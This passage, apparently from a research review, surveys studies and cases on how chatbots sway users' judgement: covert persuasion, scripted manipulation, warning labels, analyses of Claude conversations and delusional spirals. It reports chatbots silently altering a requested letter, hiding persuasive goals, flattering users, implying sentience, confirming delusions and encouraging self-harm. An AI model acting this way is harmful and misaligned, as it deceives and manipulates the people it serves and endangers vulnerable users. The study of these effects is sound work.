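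Yang then tested how people respond, using prewritten replies in place of a live model. The 360 American participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. With the assistant's help, they chose reasons for supporting the company and wrote a letter recommending it to others. When the lead investor pulled out, they decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Forty-five sent it. Participants could ask for a corrected version, and a few did. Another 60 received the letter they had asked for, and 53 sent it. The people who received the substitute felt no more strongly than this second group that the assistant was trying to change their minds.

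When Yang asked afterwards what they had finally wanted, 11 of the 45 still wanted to cancel. The assistant had changed what these people did but not what they concluded, so they don't meet even the first condition for capture. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, but the letter may not have changed all of their minds. Among people with the obedient assistant, 43% also ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70% of everyone who received the substitute. The letter may account for the difference of about 27 points. But Yang asked only after the letter had gone, so some people may have adjusted their stated intention to match what they had just sent.

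If the same thing happens over months, capture could become harder to escape. The woman might reach a conclusion of her own, ask the assistant for a warm note to her partner, and send one that still suggests she might leave. Yang considers this extension to assistants with long-term memory plausible but untested.

### Why a large effect on opinion is not capture

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest with elite debaters mentioned earlier, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two of its four experiments, AI systems moved people's opinions by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a control group. They moved opinions 6.0 points more than the debaters did, and still 4.1 points more after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them.

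In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had been the most persuasive in the earlier experiments, increased it by about 21 pence.

Part of this evidence resembles Ben's habit of accepting everything. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate. But as in the conspiracy experiments described earlier, they may have had no way to check what they read, so this is weaker evidence of deference than the puzzles.

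Effect size is also the wrong measure of capture, because it records how far a person's opinion moved, while capture depends on what could move it next. Suppose two people's ratings of a policy go from 40 to 54 after they talk to a chatbot. The next day, each reads a good article arguing the other side. One goes back to 45, and the other asks the chatbot what is wrong with the article and stays at 54. A trial that ended after the conversation would have measured the same effect for both.

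Someone could be captured without being persuaded. If a man already agrees with what a chatbot tells him, his opinion won't change, so a persuasion trial would record a score near zero for him. But he might spend a year consulting the chatbot about every objection to his opinion, until he would reverse it if the chatbot reversed its answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate their opinions again five to ten months later, and the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, the researchers detected no remaining effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants had evidently remained able to change their minds, although they may have forgotten the arguments rather than found fault with them. These results are reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about somebody who talks to the chatbot every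 evening, because each conversation could renew the effect before it fades. The researchers suggest that the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

### Minutes instead of months

Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Yang's participants spent about 16 minutes on the whole study, and Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven puzzles. Shaw and Nave call their results a snapshot and ask whether trust in AI grows or shrinks with experience. Either is possible. They cite earlier research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and their own participants rejected more bad answers when they received feedback. But a user who never discovers the mistakes has no reason to become more careful. The woman would have found out fairly soon if the chatbot had been wrong about her tax form, but not if it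 had been wrong about her partner's motives.

The tasks were also narrow. A puzzle about the price of a ball has one answer and no consequences for the person solving it, who has little reason to defend a first attempt. The live chats of Cheng and colleagues were more realistic, but each dealt with one past conflict and ended after eight turns. No chatbot in these studies had weeks to learn about someone's sister and accountant, or to explain away what they said.

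The evidence about planted mistakes comes entirely from GPT-4o, an older model than the ones in Yang's tests or the fundraising experiment. This matters less than it might seem for the puzzles, because the researchers chose the chatbot's answers. But a newer model might explain a wrong answer more convincingly, or people might defer to it more because they have seen it succeed more often. Yang tested how newer models treat a change of mind, but the people in that study read a script.

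The largest gap concerns the second condition for capture. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for a certain kind of decision over two months, and others to make those decisions without it. They would then give both groups a sound objection from an outside source, sometimes while the chatbot was available and sometimes while it was not. If the regular users gave the objection less weight than the others did, or gave it no weight until they had seen the chatbot's opinion, they would have lost some of their ability to correct the system. None of these four studies included such a test. The closest was the feedback in Shaw and Nave's study, which went to people who had used the chatbot for only a few minutes.

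## Experiments on whether people notice the influence

Those experiments measured how far people followed a chatbot, but most did not measure whether people knew they were following it. Studies of awareness often treat three questions as one: whether people notice that a chatbot has influenced them, whether noticing weakens the influence, and whether warning them helps. The answers can differ, because someone may know that a chatbot is swaying her and be swayed anyway, and a warning may help people who never notice the influence.

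### Whether people notice

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. After the other four, they chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. They then rated each act again.

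Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. For the acts that the chatbot had tried to excuse, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had also heard the chatbot argue for a stricter view of other acts, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The paper describes the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the further change could easily have been chance. Some of it might also have happened without the chatbot, because high ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed fell over the same period.

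Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them. They inferred this from the fact that people liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing, rather than asking participants directly. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a view and still like it, and it is hard to know what "convincing" means for a chatbot that has been discussing cats. The study provides little evidence about whether people noticed the persuasion, but it is reasonable evidence, from a small and young sample, that a short conversation can shift moral judgements for two weeks.

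In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared how helpful people said each source was with how much it changed their ratings. They asked 278 people how likely they would be to buy a friend each of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product after each step, which showed how far each source moved the rating, and also ranked the sources by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% or 28%.

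People had some sense of what had influenced them: the source they ranked as more helpful was also the more influential one about two-thirds of the time. When the rankings were wrong, people usually gave the reviews too much credit. But helpfulness isn't the same as influence. Suppose a buyer's rating of the camera goes from 3 to 5 after a glowing summary and stays at 5 after four glowing reviews. The summary accounts for all of the measured change, but she could reasonably say the reviews helped more, because she wouldn't have trusted the summary without them. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison. It suggests that people may underrate a source they think little of, but it doesn't show that they do so twice as often as they should.

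A more direct test is to ask people to spot the influence as it happens. In *AI Watchdog*, by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), 150 Americans planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to attempt manipulation in 10 of its 28 replies. It might flatter the user, claim to remember the smell of a bakery, or describe one hotel warmly and at length while giving a cheaper, better-rated one a single plain sentence. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the ten.

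Some of these people may have noticed but not clicked because they were busy planning a holiday. When asked afterwards how present such tactics had been, they gave average ratings of between 3.1 and 3.6 out of 7, which suggests uncertainty more than complete ignorance. People who trusted AI more reported less manipulation (a correlation of −0.33) and followed the chatbot's suggestions somewhat more often. Trust may make people less watchful, but the researchers measured it after the conversations, so noticing the manipulation may have lowered people's trust. The correlation also leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in reported awareness unexplained.

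### Recognising an influence and following it anyway

People sometimes notice the influence quite well. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three unnamed drug companies, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had chosen without regard to the participant. For half of the participants, it tied its arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, age, income and household. In this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The group also rated the chatbot's influence on them higher, at an average of 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46. The personal details made no detectable difference to how correct or trustworthy participants thought the chatbot was.

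Rahman and colleagues sum this up as "Recognizing Influence Is Not Resisting It". That describes the result fairly, since the group that reported more influence also changed its rankings more. But the study can't show whether noticing an influence weakens it, because the researchers asked about influence only after people had made their second ranking. Someone who has just moved a company from third place to first has an obvious reason to say that the chatbot influenced her, so the higher scores may simply be accurate reports. To test whether noticing helps, the researchers would have had to find out, before people made their second ranking, who had noticed the influence, or arrange for some people to notice it and others not to.

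The effect was also narrower than the headline figures suggest. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted in favour of the company the chatbot promoted by about the same amount with or without the personal details. Nobody had money at stake, and each conversation lasted at most ten minutes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment that comes closer to testing whether noticing helps. People in that experiment who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

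It isn't obvious that the investors should have resisted. Suppose the chatbot tells a nurse with two children that Company A's steady sales suit a household that can't afford a bad year. This is relevant, and she could knowingly act on it. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's ranking from six possible ones without looking at her circumstances, and she heard the case only for that one. If they had told the chatbot to put Company C first, it would have found something in her life to support that instead.

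So the nurse could know that the chatbot had changed her mind and still not know why she should resist, since good advice changes people's minds too. The reason to be suspicious is that the chatbot would have argued for its ranking whatever her life was like, and she couldn't learn this by noticing that her mind had changed.

### Two warnings with different results

Researchers can provide that knowledge in a warning and decide who receives it. Two large experiments tried this in 2026 and got different results.

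In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with and validate people even when they were wrong. The third also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

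The table compares the two longer banners with no banner. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

| What people rated after the chat | Warned of flattery | Warned of flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's honesty and ethics | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
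| How objective it was | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How likely they were to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How far they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| How willing they were to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first four changes were statistically reliable and the last two were not. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference to any of these ratings.

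Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. This is right, but the two effects were similar in size. The warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by nearly as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's competence, though only the drop in trust was statistically reliable. For the sense of being in the right, the margin of error included reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, which is only a guess, even an effect of 0.2 would be less than a third of a point.

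*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more specific warning. Its 1,500 British participants each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 public policies. About 500 saw no label, about 500 saw a prominent notice that they were dealing with AI, and about 500 saw the same notice with the chatbot's actual instructions. The instructions showed which side the chatbot would take, that it would persuade with facts and evidence, and that it had been told to conceal its goal.

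Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, by 13.1 among those who saw the AI notice, and by 6.3 among those who saw the instructions. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that disclosing the instructions reduced the rise by 6.8 points, or 0.25 standard deviations. People who saw the instructions were also more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and reported arguing back more. The AI notice probably failed because at least 98% of every group already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Since August 2026, European Union rules have required companies to make sure people know this.

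People who could see the instructions still shifted their views about half as far as the others. They didn't necessarily fail to resist, since a lobbyist's facts can be true, and someone who knows she is hearing one side may reasonably change her mind a little.

### What could explain the difference

One explanation is that the British participants learned about a definite aim, while the people discussing their own conflicts learned about a general tendency. Someone who knows that a chatbot will argue for a policy whatever its merits can discount its support for that policy. But a person who reads that a chatbot "may agree" with her even when she is wrong can't tell whether it is flattering her now, because it would also agree if she were right. The simulated user who knew about sycophancy could learn to discount it over a hundred rounds, but eight turns give a real person little evidence.

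A vague warning should still have some effect. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the right, and that the chatbot would side with her 90% of the time if she was right and 30% of the time if she was wrong. Its support should make her 75% confident. If the warning persuades her that the chatbot would side with her 60% of the time even if she was wrong, its support should make her only 60% confident. But she has to apply the warning to her own case, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not do so, because they tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves.

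The subject may also matter, because most people can give up some of their support for a policy without feeling worse about themselves, but find it harder to accept that they treated a friend badly, especially while a chatbot is being kind about it. The warnings didn't detectably reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt, so the flattery may still have influenced them through those feelings. People discussing their own conflicts also supplied the only account of what happened, so even someone who discounted everything the chatbot said may still have thought she was in the right.

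There may also have been less influence for the banners to remove. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they measured opinions before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues measured people's sense of being right only afterwards, and all their participants talked to the same flattering chatbot. The earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison either, so nobody knows how much endorsement alone had raised people's opinion of their own conduct. If that effect was small, even a warning that removed all of it would have changed people's ratings only slightly.

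The warnings in *AI Watchdog* fit more than one of these explanations. In one version, when a separate program detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider, in a message the user could dismiss. People who received these warnings followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, while people who received no help followed 71.7%. Of those who received the warnings, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who received no help. Unlike the general banner, the warnings concerned a particular reply, but they also concerned hotels and presentations rather than the user's own conduct. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

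These warnings reduced compliance without making people flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. Recognising an influence therefore isn't necessary for resisting it, nor is it sufficient. The interruption alone may have made people look at the alternatives, whether or not they formed a view of the chatbot. Requiring a written reply to each warning didn't clearly help, since compliance in that group was 63.0%, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from either of the other two figures.

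An obvious next experiment would test whether telling people a chatbot's aim affects them more than warning them of a general tendency. The flattering chatbot in the study of conflicts had been instructed to treat the user as justified, but the banner told people only that it "may agree" with them. Researchers could show some users the real instruction and see whether they became less sure of themselves. If they did, the banner's vagueness would explain much of the difference; otherwise, the explanation would more likely lie in how people judge their own conduct.

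Even if disclosing the instruction worked, it might not help the woman with the catering firm, because nobody instructed her chatbot to take her side. If it did so because of how the company trained it, the most honest label would be the vague kind. It might be more useful to warn her how often that model sides with whoever is telling the story, if someone had measured this on disputes like hers.

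### From short sessions to capture

These experiments suggest that ordinary users notice some of a chatbot's influence during a short session, miss many of its particular moves, and don't reliably correct their conclusions after a general warning. They don't establish that a captured person cannot notice, because none of them tested for capture or resembled the woman's two months of evenings with the chatbot. Longer use could make noticing easier by giving her more chances to catch the chatbot contradicting itself, or harder by giving her more time to forget what she thought at the start.

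People who didn't notice the influence may still have been able to. Most people planning the trip to Paris weren't looking for manipulation, and the British participants became more aware of persuasion once they had read the chatbot's instructions. The researchers could detect the influence only because they had comparison groups or earlier ratings. A single user has no comparison group, so even someone who judges quite independently might do badly on these tests.

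A captured person might also do well on these measures. If the woman had to rate the chatbot's influence from 1 to 7, she might readily answer 5, because it had "helped her see" what her partner was doing. She would be admitting the influence while taking the conclusion for her own judgement. To test the third condition for capture, researchers would need to ask what she thinks she would have concluded without the chatbot, and compare her answer with some evidence.

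The study of investors suggests a way to get that evidence. Its screen showed participants their original ranking next to the chatbot's throughout the conversation, so they could easily see how far they had moved. Researchers could similarly record what people think about a decision before they first discuss it with a chatbot, then show them the record two months later. If heavy users were surprised by their old opinions and began to question the new ones, they would have missed the change mainly because they had no record of their earlier views, not because they were unable to notice it.

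## What real conversations and case reports show

The woman with the catering firm wrote to her chatbot for two months, far longer than any conversation in those experiments. Evidence about long use has to come from conversations people had for their own reasons. The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic and the other two are at the University of Toronto.

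### A million and a half conversations

Sharma and colleagues wanted to measure disempowerment, which they think can happen in three ways. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort his beliefs about reality by leading him to think the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might distort his value judgement by leading him to put the local economy first when that isn't what he really cares about. Or he might know what he thinks but ask the chatbot to write his public comment, and send one that doesn't express his view, which would distort his action.

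They don't treat deference as harmful in itself. A child rightly defers to a parent, and in their view deference disempowers people only if it leads them to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Disempowerment therefore differs from capture. A stamp dealer captured by excellent software would believe the truth about nearly every stamp, so her beliefs about stamps would hardly make her count as disempowered. Someone who accepts one false answer about a museum's opening hours is slightly disempowered, but she isn't captured if she would believe the sign on the door over that answer.

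A transcript rarely shows what a user valued beforehand or did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, a user who occasionally asks the chatbot's opinion counts as mild, and one who says something like "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe. To protect privacy, the researchers then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its account of the study.

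| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates could be well off. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are rare, even a few errors can distort the rates. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would make up about two-thirds of the figure for beliefs. The first model also filtered out roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the second, which would lower the rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as precise.

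The rates also count conversations, not people. One in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations in the sample, which could have come from 1,150 users or from a hundred heavy users. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they could have missed someone like the woman with the catering firm. If she opened a new chat every evening, the model would have processed sixty separate conversations in which a user asked for advice about her business partner, and might have rated most of them mild.

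Her evenings resemble the conversations the model flagged. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. The beliefs at risk of distortion were most often about what somebody else thought or felt. The risk usually came from flattering agreement with what the user already suspected and rarely from outright invention, and users seldom pushed back.

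Some of the most extreme conversations are poor examples of capture. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. These users may have handed over a great deal, but they did so openly, so they don't meet the third condition. The researchers also found heavily dependent users who dismissed therapy or their families as no help. This is closer to the second condition but doesn't meet it, since a person can find her family unhelpful without having asked a chatbot what to make of them.

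### Regret, approval and a rise over time

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

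Users whose actions were distorted had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and soon wished they hadn't. The summaries, which don't reproduce users' exact words, include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users were harmed, but their regret is also a sign that they kept some independence, because they were comparing the message with their own judgement. Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories, however, went on believing them, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements. These users are more likely to be cases of capture, although a single conversation can't show whether a friend later talked them out of it.

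Sharma and colleagues found no signs of distorted value judgements in the main sample. People would have had nothing to complain about if they had taken the chatbot's moral verdicts for their own, or if no distortion had occurred, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher approval rate than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but still above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, who studies chatbots and mental health, worries that people confuse feeling good with making progress. The ratings are consistent with that worry, and they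 suggest that a company couldn't find its captured users by looking for dissatisfied ones.

In the same sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have produced the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about broken code. If a new model prevents 300 of those complaints, the same 20 worrying conversations make up almost 3% of the total instead of 2%.

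### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected chat logs from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered an advertised survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out eight logs that weren't in English, along with logs that were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. That left 19 people and 391,562 messages. Since everyone in the sample had shown delusional thinking, the study can describe what such conversations are like but not how often they happen.

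After reading logs, the researchers listed 28 things a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings or a dismissal of evidence against the user's theory. They had one of Google's Gemini models check every message against the list. In a test on 280 randomly chosen messages, the model found 49 matches, while a majority of human raters found only 25, so some of the study's percentages are probably too high.

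With that caution, the logs contain a great deal of flattery. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, although this includes summing up what the user had just said, which can be ordinary courtesy. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas are stronger evidence of flattery. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and the users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

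Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued over 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Such messages may have prolonged the conversations, but someone who is already absorbed in a conversation is also more likely to declare love in it.

One of the 19 cases clearly illustrates the second condition for capture. The user had been discussing whether AI was sentient and brought the chatbot evidence against the idea, including articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and then persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others had worked hard to suppress, a belief that gives a person reason to distrust friends who object.

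The gravest failures in the logs can happen without capture. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide. Replies that encourage or facilitate self-harm are dangerous to someone in despair whether or not the chatbot has taken over their judgement, and a captured person may never face that danger.

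### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Allan Brooks's case is known in more detail than most, because Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied his chats in full. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, begins the story on 6 May 2025 in Cobourg, Ontario, when Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi. Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain it further. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf against OpenAI, he had been using ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and other work tasks, and had no history of mental illness.

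Over the next 21 days he spent more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, an average of over 14 hours a day. He came to believe that he had devised a mathematical theory capable of breaking sophisticated encryption. The Logic, citing his complaint, reports that he also believed at least one national security agency was watching him. In CP24's *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* (2025), he told a television interviewer that he had felt obliged to warn the authorities before his discovery caused a global disaster. Tech Justice Law adds that he withdrew from his family and business and, at the chatbot's urging, contacted many people to promote the discovery.

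Brooks doubted the discovery and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Each time, it reassured him that the discovery was real. Fortune (2025) reports that he finally stopped believing in it with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Adler later ran Brooks's transcript through automatic tests that OpenAI had helped to develop. According to Futurism, the tests detected "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and praise of Brooks's uniqueness in more than 90%. These percentages would be easier to interpret with scores from ordinary conversations for comparison, since a chatbot helping someone with a spreadsheet also agrees most of the time. Much of the rest of the story comes from Brooks and his lawyers, who have a reason to present the chatbot as the cause of what happened.

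If their account is broadly right, Brooks met the first condition for capture for most of the three weeks. He had no theory when he asked about pi. He probably wouldn't have developed one if ChatGPT had told him early on that his ideas were well known or mistaken, because he gave up the theory after getting a different assessment elsewhere.

Brooks also met the second condition for a time. He asked for a reality check 50 times, so he was trying to find out whether he was wrong. But he was asking ChatGPT, the source he needed to check, like Roxanne with her petrol gauge. He regained the use of independent checks when he eventually consulted Gemini and let its answer count against ChatGPT's. The woman with the catering firm would have pasted Gemini's reply into her usual chat and asked what was wrong with it.

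The third condition is the hardest to judge. Brooks thought of the discovery as his own, but he asked so often whether it was real that he doesn't seem to have mistaken the chatbot's confidence for his. In the television interview he said he had "followed its instructions", but he said this six months later, after filing a lawsuit, and he may have felt quite differently in May. On balance, his case looks like a few weeks of capture that ended when he tried a source outside the loop.

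### Capture, delusion and overvalued ideas

People often describe such cases as "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a broad clinical condition in which delusions occur alongside hallucinations, disorganised thought and difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues quote a psychiatric manual's definition of a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. They prefer the term "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

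Psychiatrists also recognise the overvalued idea, which is milder than a delusion. The person holds it far more strongly than the evidence warrants, but will concede that a critic has a point if the critic approaches them in the right way. A man who is sure that a government tracker is hidden in his tooth has a delusion if he still believes it after the dentist removes the tooth and breaks it open. A man who fasts until he is ill because he expects God to heal him may have an overvalued idea if he can still admit that his doctor's worries are reasonable.

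Both terms describe how a belief responds to evidence in general, whereas capture depends on where the belief gets its support. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the chatbot reverses its position. If it tells the man with the tracker that there is no such device, he will probably conclude that the government has tampered with the chatbot too. If it tells the woman with the catering firm that her partner has been loyal all along, she will agree within a few evenings and feel that she has thought it through. A captured person's belief can therefore be very easy to change, as long as the change comes from the chatbot.

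A person can be both captured and deluded, and one condition could lead to the other, which makes Eugene Torres's case hard to classify. Longreads (2025), introducing the New York Times report on him, quotes ChatGPT telling him that the world "was built to contain you" and says he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes what appears to be the same man, a 42-year-old accountant in New York who came to believe he was living in a simulation. When he asked whether he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it completely, the chatbot assured him that he wouldn't fall. The delusion reportedly lifted after he asked the chatbot more questions. If so, it wasn't fixed in the sense the manual requires, and it may have depended on the chatbot's answers. But Chandra and colleagues describe Torres as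 continuing to spiral after he had begun to suspect the chatbot, so his recovery may not have been that simple.

A therapist described a childhood friend whose belief was closer to an overvalued idea. The friend runs his own business and inspects bridges for his city, and he showed no sign of delusion in daily life. He asked the therapist for "academic guidance" on a theory that would unite Newton, Einstein and quantum physics, which he had developed over nearly 5,000 pages of conversation with a chatbot persona called Lux. He believed he had been careful because he had asked Lux hundreds of times to check the work for errors, and it reassured him that Lux always admitted a mistake when he pointed one out.

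That reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because Lux's admissions covered only mistakes the friend had already found. The therapist showed him some of the flaws in his method, but this took a knowledge of chatbots that nobody else close to him had, and it only partly worked. The friend could listen to criticism, so he was probably not deluded. He still seems to have met the second condition for capture, since nearly all of his checking went through Lux.

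### How common severe cases are

None of these sources measures how common capture is. The nearest figures concern conversations that might lead to it or patients who have become ill. Sharma and colleagues' rate of 1 in 1,300, for example, covers any conversation in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, even if the user later checked what Claude had said.

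Few cases appear in medical records. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatrists' case notes from a large health service, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. The notes record only what patients mentioned and doctors wrote down, and they include only people already receiving psychiatric care. Brooks and the therapist's friend might not have been among them. One trainee psychiatrist who had been mostly sceptical about AI psychosis began to take it more seriously after accepting that the people in the usual examples wouldn't be expected to turn up at a clinic or an emergency department.

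OpenAI has much better data and has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. But Georgetown Law objects that the company doesn't describe its method in detail or promise regular updates, and points to OpenAI's own warning that later figures may not be comparable. Outsiders therefore can't use these estimates to tell whether the problem is growing.

Sceptics suspect that many of these people would have become ill anyway, and that journalists and campaigners are giving an old problem a new name. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* points out that frightening stories about technology attract readers, and that several groups have reasons to want a panic, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and therapists who may lose clients to chatbots. It also accepts that the stories have some basis, and connects them with a withdrawn version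 of GPT-4o that flattered even people with obvious delusions.

Case reports can't answer the sceptics, because some chatbot users would develop delusions anyway. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. Suppose that each year 1 person in 10,000 develops a delusion for the first time, for reasons unrelated to AI. Then more than 80,000 users would do so in a year. Many of them would tell the chatbot about their delusions, and some of the transcripts would be as alarming as those that Moore and colleagues collected.

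The absence of earlier illness in Brooks and Torres is only weak evidence that chatbots were responsible, since anybody's first episode comes after a period without one. The transcripts show that chatbots helped determine what people believed and encouraged them to act on it. Even someone who was going to become ill anyway might have been better off with a friend who told him to get some sleep. Sharma and colleagues also found that signs of harm were more common among vulnerable users. This fits both the sceptics' view that these people were already at risk and the view that chatbots do most damage to people at risk. To separate the two, researchers would need to follow heavy and light chatbot users who are otherwise similar, and see whether more of the heavy users become ill.

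The sceptics' argument is about illness, so it is much weaker when applied to capture. The woman with the catering firm has no symptoms to relabel, and it makes little sense to say that she would have handed over her judgement of her partner anyway. She might have handed it to someone else, such as her sister, but her sister would not always have been available.

### Whether newer chatbots agree less

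Many of the best-known cases involve GPT-4o. In Moore and colleagues' study, it accounted for 81% of the chats whose model they could identify. If newer models flatter people less, these cases may overstate the risk users now face.

Outside tests suggest some improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports 56 test conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, reinforced delusions less and was less likely to escalate them. The results were quite different when the researchers sent similar messages through the API, which software developers use. Nearly all automated testing relies on the API, so published scores may not reflect how the models behave in the app.

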